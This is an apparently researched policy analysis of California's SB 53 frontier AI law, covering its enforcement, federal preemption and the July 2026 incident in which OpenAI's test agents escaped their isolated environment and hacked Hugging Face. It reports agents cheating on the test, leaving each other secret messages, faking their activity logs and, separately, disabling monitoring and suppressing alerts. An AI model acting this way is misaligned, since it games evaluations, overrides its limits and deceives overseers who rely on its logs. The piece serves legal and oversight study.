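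A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on that model. If so, Google may have published its transparency report a week late, since SB 53 requires one by the day of release. But the evidence is circumstantial, and outsiders cannot see which model Google was using.

### What the public cannot see

Transparency reports are the easiest part of SB 53 to check. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card, for example, summarizes OpenAI's risk assessments and describes outside testing, as the law requires of large developers. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards with only about 10 hours of manual work, the kind of unflattering detail that a developer could legally leave out.

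Nobody outside the companies and the state can similarly check the summaries of risk from internal use. A developer on the default schedule should have sent the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) three summaries by the end of September 2026. But a company can choose a different schedule, and it owes a summary only if it has made an assessment. Cal OES provides a portal for confidential submissions but does not disclose how many it has received or from whom.

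The public also does not know whether any company has filed a critical safety incident report. If none has, that could mean companies are hiding incidents or that nothing has met the law's narrow definitions. The first annual report, due in 2027, should include some information about the incidents the office has reviewed. It may not show whether companies have been sending their internal-use summaries, because the law only requires the report to cover incidents.

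Legislators have also had trouble finding out whether developers are complying. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, seven months after SB 53 took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Mission Local reported. She chairs the Assembly privacy committee, which examined the bill before it passed. Her remark is not evidence that companies are breaking the law, and several of their frameworks are public.

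It is also unclear which companies have to comply. California has no public register of large frontier developers, so a company missing from the list of published frameworks might be breaking the law or might fall below its thresholds. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed which companies the rules should cover as one of California's implementation choices.

### Penalties and staff

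By early December 2026, California had not publicly sought an SB 53 penalty over any company's framework or transparency report, or over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Its November lawsuit against OpenAI arose from the break-in at Hugging Face. This does not mean that the state has cleared anyone, because the law is less than a year old and the attorney general's office does not normally discuss investigations.

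California has planned for a small enforcement staff. The Department of Justice's early estimate of eight people included staff to handle incident reports, which another office now handles. In the fall of 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). These hires would help enforce all of California's recent AI laws, so they would spend only part of their time on SB 53.

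Neither the Office of Emergency Services nor the attorney general's office appears to have published how many people work on SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services has at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report on putting the law into effect. The attorney general would need similar expertise to pursue a case like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. There, the state might have to show that OpenAI had misjudged its model's autonomy, which the company itself had no reliable way to measure.

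## Why did the Hugging Face break-in fall outside the reporting rules?

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the July 2026 break-in injured nobody. The fourth involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. California officials said within weeks that the break-in did not meet the threshold. Their reading was defensible at the time, but evidence that came out later in August weakened it.

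### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models worked as agents, performing tasks on their own, in an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to leave that environment. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test.

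The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets and applications.

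Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model it had not released. KQED reported that OpenAI also told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI published a longer report on August 26.

### Applying SB 53's four definitions

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered in July whether the law required OpenAI to report the break-in. They thought the answer was unclear, but that OpenAI arguably had no such duty.

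SB 53's first definition covers unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. The agents' known targets at Hugging Face were datasets and computer systems, and nobody was hurt.

The second covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The break-in followed two of the routes in the statute, because the models carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the damage was far below $1 billion, and there were no casualties.

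The third covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt.

That leaves deception, which has three conditions. An incident must meet them all.

**Deceiving the developer.** The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and Arnold and Llerena thought one could read the events either way. An agent that gets past a barrier has not necessarily deceived anyone. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, published their findings. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log that the developer relies on for monitoring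 is deception on any ordinary reading, so the evidence that this condition was met is much stronger now than it was in July.

Deceptive behavior is reportable only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes this kind of test is too broad. Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably met the condition, and their reading fits the words of the statute better. If the law excluded every evaluation, a company could avoid reporting almost anything a model did during testing.

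Arnold and Llerena considered a **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest condition to satisfy. Better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and a break-in with little financial damage is far less serious than 50 casualties. However, the legislature wrote this definition for incidents that have not yet hurt anyone, so the absence of harm does not rule out a material increase in risk. The break-in showed that hundreds of agents could attack an outside company for days without their developer noticing, which is fairly direct evidence of a risk that the statute names.

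OpenAI therefore had a reasonable argument for not reporting, though it became weaker after August. A cautious company would have reported anyway, since reporting takes little effort and the report stays confidential.

Another discovery at OpenAI may fit the fourth definition better. In early October the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If they did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to decide whether suppressing an alert is deceptive and whether the behavior showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public does not know whether OpenAI filed a report.

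The result would have been the same in New York and Illinois. Arnold and Llerena point out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's SB 53. New York's law was also not yet in force.

### How the state defended its reading

The Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the break-in on August 10. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold". He said this about two weeks before OpenAI published its longer report and before the outside investigators described the faked logs.

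The office kept its position after those reports came out. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but in this incident a developer's own models had escaped and attacked another company. That is much closer to what the legislature was worried about when it passed the law than, for example, criminals hacking OpenAI's payroll would be.

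Newsom's office replied that the state could update SB 53, but the gap will remain until the legislature does. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong and that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill Newsom would sign. He added that the work was not finished.

The definitions are also hard to apply, because a company has to know whether its model was deceptive, and what the behavior implies about catastrophic risk, before it knows whether it must report. Those are often the questions an investigation is supposed to answer. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting rules should produce this information rather than depend on someone already having it. They would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such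 as hacking, or expose a failure of safety measures.

Such a rule would bring in more reports, and some would be trivial. Bommasani and colleagues warned California about this when they recommended starting with a short list. Arnold and Llerena answer that a wide list is reasonable when each report requires so little, and that companies could combine less urgent incidents in periodic reports. Their answer is persuasive for frontier developers because there are so few of them, and a state office could read several hundred short reports a year.

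### What a report would have added

A mandatory report on the break-in would have added very little in this case. OpenAI would have owed the state only a brief report, and it voluntarily published more than that on July 21.

A reporting requirement could have mattered much more for events that OpenAI did not publicize. The company told the attorney general's investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported. The 80 probably vary widely in seriousness. In an earlier case, in May 2026, agents hijacked a German website, and Reuters revealed OpenAI's connection months later. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Mission Local says SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

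The outside investigation did not fully make up for the lack of reports, because OpenAI set its terms. METR and Redwood Research examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. A regulator would want to know these things, but SB 53's short incident report would not have included this information either.

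The state may have learned more from OpenAI's confidential summaries of internal-use risks, if the company assessed those risks after the break-in.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He did not say which ones he meant. The bill's list of reportable events makes it possible to check:

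| Event listed in SB 1047 | The July break-in |
|---|---|
| A model acts on its own, other than at a user's request | Yes: OpenAI asked for a hacking test, and the agents attacked a real company |
| Weights escape, or someone steals, leaks, misuses or gains unauthorized access to them | Not on the known facts |
| Technical or administrative controls fail critically | Yes: the isolated environment did not hold, and OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the attack |
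| Someone uses a model without authorization to cause or enable a critical harm | No: the harm was far too small |

Meeting one criterion was enough, even if the incident happened during testing and nobody was hurt or deceived. The models would almost certainly have been covered models, given what OpenAI spends on training.

But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. This resembles the condition in SB 53 that Arnold and Llerena found hardest to meet, so Wiener's claim is less certain than he made it sound. OpenAI could have argued that its agents were only pursuing a good test score, and that a site for sharing AI models is not critical infrastructure. The attorney general could have answered that hundreds of uncontrolled agents with advanced hacking skills were attacking outside systems, which made a disaster more likely for as long as the attack lasted.

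The attorney general has the stronger argument. SB 1047 did not require the increase in risk to be material, and its damage threshold for some harms was $500 million, half of SB 53's. Wiener is probably right, though a company that didn't want to report would have had an argument to make in court.

New York's June 2025 bill would have covered the break-in more clearly, because it required only demonstrable evidence of an increased risk. The break-in revealed how poorly OpenAI could contain its models, so it was good evidence of danger even if it created none itself.

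Under SB 1047's 72-hour deadline, the state would probably have learned of the July break-in only a few days earlier. An earlier report about the German website might have been more valuable, because the attorney general could have started asking questions before July. That depends on how much OpenAI knew at the time. The state alleges that the company ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the break-in. OpenAI could have violated SB 1047's reporting rule by ignoring them, but it would have had nothing to report if it hadn't noticed them.

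### Would either law have prevented it?

Companies report incidents after they happen, so even a perfect definition of a reportable incident would not have kept the agents contained. Preventing such incidents depends on the rules for how a company tests and uses its models.

Nathan Calvin, whose organization sponsored SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let California start setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. The bill did require both, but its yearly audits were to begin only in January 2026, so OpenAI's first might not have been finished by July. A good auditor would have looked at how the company isolated and monitored its tests, but might not have found the weakness that the agents used, since OpenAI's own security staff had not.

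SB 1047's ban on using a dangerous model might not have applied, because it exempted reasonable evaluation. The state would have had to show that it was unreasonable to test hacking skills with the filters off in an environment that could fail. That argument is plausible, but companies have to run tests like this one to find out what their models can do, and the results are more accurate without the filters. The shutdown capability that the bill required would also have been of limited use, because OpenAI did not know that there was anything to shut down.

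SB 53's ability to prevent such incidents depended on what OpenAI had promised in its own framework. If OpenAI had promised a particular kind of monitoring and failed to provide it, the state could seek a penalty even though the break-in was not reportable.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the break-in, and on September 30 he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

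The suit relies on two general laws, neither of which mentions AI. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against something that interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself.

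The California Attorney General says the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, and tested them without safeguards in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information and on OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also alleges that the company obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

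OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He also promised to keep working with the attorney general. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his first point, but the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions depends on what the company said and knew.

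The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but neither the caption nor the introduction's summary of the state's case mentions SB 53. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 as one of the "unlawful" practices, because a company can violate the Unfair Competition Law by breaking another law.

The complaint does accuse OpenAI of the sort of conduct that SB 53 prohibits, which is failing to follow its own policies. One of these policies was a promise of continuous, robust monitoring in the Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. OpenAI wrote a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. If the promise was missing from that document, the company could argue that SB 53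 did not make it binding.

### Why use general law?

Bonta does not have to settle that question under the Unfair Competition Law. He can argue that OpenAI misled people by making a safety promise and breaking it, whichever document contained the promise. He also does not need to connect the company's statements to catastrophic risk, as he would under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reported that the state wants the court to make OpenAI change its business practices. SB 53 provides for fines but gives the attorney general no comparable power to seek such an order.

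The general law's fines are smaller. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every person OpenAI misled. Bonta is also asking for restitution and any profits from the alleged violations, which could be worth more than the fines.

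His choice of law does not prove that OpenAI complied with SB 53, or that SB 53 has no rule against what the company did. A prosecutor with two statutes available often picks the one with broader remedies and fewer conditions. The choice does weaken the claim that, because the break-in was not reportable, California could do nothing about it.

Opponents of special AI laws can fairly cite the suit as evidence that existing law already covers dangerous testing. Officials in states without a frontier AI law also relied on existing law. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) led a coalition of 15 states that told OpenAI to stop the tests until it could show it was able to run them responsibly. The coalition thought OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From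 OpenAI*.

But an attorney general has to hear about an incident before investigating it. Bonta could start with the break-in because Hugging Face had noticed it and both companies had made it public. He learned only by investigating that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. He says the company still refuses to give him detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

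## Can states regulate frontier AI when the federal government objects?

States can regulate frontier AI for now, because a state law stays in force until Congress overrides it or a court blocks it, and neither has happened to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. President Trump opposes state AI laws and has told federal lawyers to challenge them, but he cannot repeal them. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over either law. The bigger threat to both laws is in Congress, where a bipartisan House bill would replace them with stricter federal rules.

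### How a state law can fall

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override state laws by passing a statute. This is called preemption. The statute can explicitly bar states from regulating a subject. Even if it doesn't, a court can find that a state law conflicts with it, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals. A federal agency's regulations can also preempt state laws if Congress gave the agency authority over the subject.

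The Constitution also limits states when Congress has not acted. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate trade, a state may not discriminate against other states' businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. The First Amendment restricts when a government can compel a company to speak, including by publishing information.

An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, so it cannot displace state law by itself. The Supreme Court enforced a similar limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), when it held that Texas did not have to obey a memorandum from President George W. Bush telling state courts to comply with an international court's ruling about Mexican prisoners.

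Foreign affairs are a narrow exception. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose their Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with agreements the president had made with foreign governments. An international agreement on AI might support a similar argument against SB 53, but Trump did not rely on one in his order.

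### The December 2025 order

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. In the text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that 50 sets of state rules would burden companies, especially startups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. The one law he singled out was Colorado's, on discrimination by automated systems. He gave federal agencies several ways to put pressure on states:

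- The attorney general would set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, including any that may unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information.
- States on the list would lose some federal broadband money, and agencies would consider withholding other grants from states that enforce such laws.
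- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.
- Two White House advisers would draft a preemption law for Congress.

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026, in a memo to Department of Justice staff (*Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the task force cannot suspend a state law itself, so the department has to sue and persuade a court to issue an injunction. The order lets the task force challenge laws that are not on the Commerce Department's list, although the article treats a referral from Commerce as a necessary first step.

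The FCC's part of the order is the most direct threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both are mainly disclosure laws. But Congress gave the FCC authority over communications by wire and radio, and it is doubtful that this covers how a company tests an AI model. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the agency's attempt to block all state net-neutrality rules, because the agency had disclaimed the authority it needed to regulate net neutrality itself. An FCC standard for AI models could similarly fail for lack of authority.

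The federal government could make a state law expensive to keep by withholding grants, but the law would remain in force. States could also sue over any grant condition that Congress had not authorized.

### What Congress has tried

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Moratorium in Trump's tax and spending bill | No enforcement of most AI-specific laws for 10 years | The Senate removed it by 99 to 1 on July 1 |
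| December 2025 | Preemption clause for the annual defense bill | Would have overridden state AI laws | Left out of the final bill |
| March 20, 2026 | White House legislative framework | Asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws | A recommendation only |
| June 4, 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft | Three-year preemption of laws on AI development | Its sponsors reworked part of it into the FRONTIER Act |
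| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Preempts state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Sent to House committees; not enacted |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Would override state AI laws | Under negotiation; not enacted |

The Senate had already softened the 2025 moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money, and only one senator, Thom Tillis, voted to keep it. The attempt to preempt state laws through the defense bill failed partly because Republicans objected, including Senator Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, called preemption "AI Amnesty" in a message quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). Trump signed the order targeting state laws days after the defense bill attempt failed.

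The White House continued to seek preemption in its March 2026 framework, which covered seven areas, including child protection and free speech, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft paired preemption with federal rules for frontier models, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes.

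The two sponsors narrowed the preemption over the next seven weeks. That persuaded Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, to endorse the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempts state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

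The FRONTIER Act would require a good deal more than the state laws do. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes these provisions:

| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heavier duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over three years |
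| Audits | None | Yearly, with continuous outside assessment of the very largest developers |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if someone dies or is hurt | Reportable, with no injury condition in the summary |
| Power to stop a model | None | The commerce secretary can suspend its development, release or internal use if catastrophe is imminent |
| Maximum penalty for ordinary violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |

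A violation lasting 100 days could cost up to $100 million. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. State attorneys general could also choose to receive incident reports and enforce the federal rules.

In return, states could no longer impose their own rules on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law as the kind of statutes the clause targets, so the clause appears to cover existing laws despite the phrase "new substantive obligations". States would keep their general laws, so California could still sue OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance. California's whistleblower protections might survive too, since the summary doesn't include employment rules among the preempted subjects.

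Senate negotiators were considering a bill closer to SB 1047. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Supporters of strict regulation might gladly give up SB 53 for such a bill, but they would lose if the final deal overrode state laws without imposing duties on AI companies, as the 2025 moratorium would have done.

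### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on safety. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president presented the accord as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

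The accord does not displace any state law, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation. Its signatories are American companies, so the exception for agreements with foreign governments does not apply. The accord could give the states more to enforce. If a company writes the promised audits into its frontier AI framework, California could penalize it for skipping them, and New York could do the same from January 2027. A company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit of its safeguards against catastrophic risk could violate both states' bans on misleading statements.

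The accord's main effect on the states may be political. Neither state requires audits, so opponents of state regulation can argue that cooperation with Washington has achieved more than state law. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary promise, and if the promise is not in the company's framework, state regulators cannot make the company explain why it withdrew.

### Who has sued

The Justice Department first tried to invalidate a state AI law after the order by challenging Colorado's, the first known attempt according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the department joined the case on April 24. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department relies on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The department argues that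 Colorado forces developers to discriminate and also permits them to discriminate to promote diversity. That argument wouldn't work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which have no rules about discrimination.

xAI has also sued California over a different law, on training data, while publishing a framework that declares its compliance with SB 53. Developers have little reason to attack SB 53 while it costs them so little, and a lawsuit would draw attention to their safety records. A company facing a penalty would have much more reason to raise the constitutional arguments, so the lack of a challenge so far is weak evidence that the laws would survive one.

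SB 53 currently has little federal law to conflict with, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it. A challenger would therefore probably argue that the statute interferes with interstate commerce or free speech.

### Do the laws burden interstate commerce too much?

The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned a California ballot measure that banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. Five also rejected the producers' claim that this law burdened trade too heavily, though for different reasons.

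*Ross* helps California and New York. A developer in Texas that sells to Californians is in much the same position as a pig farmer in Iowa, and can't defeat SB 53 just by showing that it has to change what it does in Texas. Neither law favors local companies. New York's law applies mostly to companies based elsewhere, but that is because the industry is in California.

A court could still weigh the burden on trade against the local benefit. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), an even-handed law fails only if the burden is clearly excessive, and most of the justices in *Ross* kept that test. The benefit of SB 53 is uncertain, since a published plan prevents an attack only if it leads a company to take better precautions. But the burden is small for companies that already wrote such plans. A challenger would have a stronger case if states imposed contradictory rules, such as one requiring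 companies to publish what another made them keep secret. California and New York do not, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both states' ordinary deadlines.

The states' position is weakest when a model has no connection to them. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside a state. A company that trained a model in Texas, used it only there and did no business in California could reasonably object to sending California summaries of its internal use. New York avoids most of this problem by covering only models that are at least partly in the state.

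### Do the laws compel speech?

Courts usually strike down laws that force people to express a particular message. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), they are more lenient when a law requires a business to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, such as an ingredients label.

Two 2024 rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show the limits of that rule. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The businesses had to show those assessments only to the attorney general, so confidentiality alone may not protect the summaries SB 53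 requires.

A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to give opinions on a disputed subject, since some people in the industry consider catastrophic risk science fiction. California could answer that the laws in the 2024 cases pushed companies to judge other people's lawful speech, while SB 53 asks how they keep a product from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. A company may also write in its framework that it thinks the risk is small. California has the better argument, but its strength varies with the duty:

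| Duty | First Amendment challenge | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts in a transparency report; New York's registration | Weak | The information is factual and ordinary |
| Incident reports | Fairly weak | They are mostly factual, though a company may have to judge how far an event raised the risk |
| Frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | Strongest | They ask for the company's judgment about disputed risks |
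| Ban on misleading statements | Weak for claims about products | States can punish misleading advertising, but an executive's remarks in a policy debate have more protection |
| Following the framework | Weak | The duty governs what the company does |

If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the duty to follow one would lose most of its value.

xAI's challenge to California's training-data law, AB 2013, is the nearest thing to a test case. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they use to train generative AI. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before it took effect, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company claims violations of the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains.

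In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to block California's AI training-data transparency law while xAI's lawsuit against it continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that the judge wrote that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not shown it was likely to win. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and xAI had to show that the law would make it disclose actual trade secrets. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reported that the judge found the claim too abstract. The same claim would be harder to make against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because both let companies redact trade secrets.

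xAI did win one point that would help anyone challenging SB 53. The judge let it sue before California had tried to enforce the law, because the state would not rule out doing so.

The case is now before the Ninth Circuit. In July, the Knight Institute filed a brief arguing that the public needs such disclosures because large technology companies control what outsiders can learn about their systems (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). On November 18, xAI asked the court to reverse the March ruling, and the court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

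Writing the frameworks that SB 53 requires takes more judgment than describing datasets. A broad First Amendment win for xAI would therefore put that requirement at risk, while a win for California would do less to help it. Neither result would bind the federal courts in New York, which are under a different appeals court.

### Should states be doing this at all?

The main argument in Trump's order is that state laws create a patchwork of different rules, but the California and New York laws are poor examples of this problem. A company can use one set of documents for both, and New York's extra duties fall mainly on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The order's particular concern was startups, most of which never train a model using 10^26 operations.

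The two laws may not stay similar, though. New York's legislature first passed a very different bill, and the laws match because Hochul insisted on a rewrite. New York's regulator can add reporting duties, California's legislature can change its definitions, and each new state law makes it harder to keep them all aligned. Companies that want a single national rule are right that only Congress can create a lasting one.

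Supporters of state action often describe the states as laboratories, where one can try a policy and others can learn from the result. That argument is in tension with the answer to complaints about a patchwork of state laws, which is that California's and New York's laws are nearly identical. Complying with two such similar laws costs developers little, but comparing them will teach lawmakers little about whether audits or a duty of care would work better. New York's 72-hour deadline and its power to write new rules are among the few experiments so far.

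The federal government has a stronger claim on national security. Its agencies hold classified intelligence about weapons programs and foreign hackers, and a state office cannot judge a biological threat as well without it. States are also short of specialists. New York announced its AI office's first full-time hire only in September 2026. These are good reasons to leave decisions about blocking a model to the federal government, as the FRONTIER Act would. They are weaker objections to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mostly require companies to explain their own precautions. Both laws also allow redactions for national security and let officials share reports with the federal government.

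Opponents also object that California's legislature can in effect set rules for companies and customers across the country, although most Americans have no vote there. Congress can correct that, but so far it has been slower than the states. SB 53 became law less than nine months after it was introduced, while members of Congress have been trying to preempt state AI laws since May 2025 without passing either a ban on them or a federal replacement. A moratorium in 2025 would have left the public with no frontier safety statute when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a year later, although SB 53 did not require a report of that attack.

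## Are states restoring what they dropped?

Illinois has restored one of the provisions that California and New York dropped, and from 2028 will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited. Shutdown powers, wider incident reports and limits on release are still only proposals. Many of these proposals now come from Newsom's administration, although he vetoed similar provisions in 2024.

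| Dropped provision | Enacted | Ordered | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Illinois: yearly from 2028. California: voluntary verification, and rules for auditors | California: a study of mandatory verification, and earlier deadlines for the two auditing laws | California: mandatory independent testing |
| Shutdown capability | None | California: a study of a "kill switch" | California: shutdown protocols that outsiders verify, and state power to order an emergency shutdown |
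| Wider incident reporting | None | California: a study of a wider definition | California: expanded reporting |
| Limits on release | None | None | California: baseline safety standards. New York: court orders to stop deployment |

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in at the company ten days after the signing, so the break-in cannot have prompted the law.

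Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois act closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Like those laws, it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and transparency reports, and to send the state summaries of risks from internal use.

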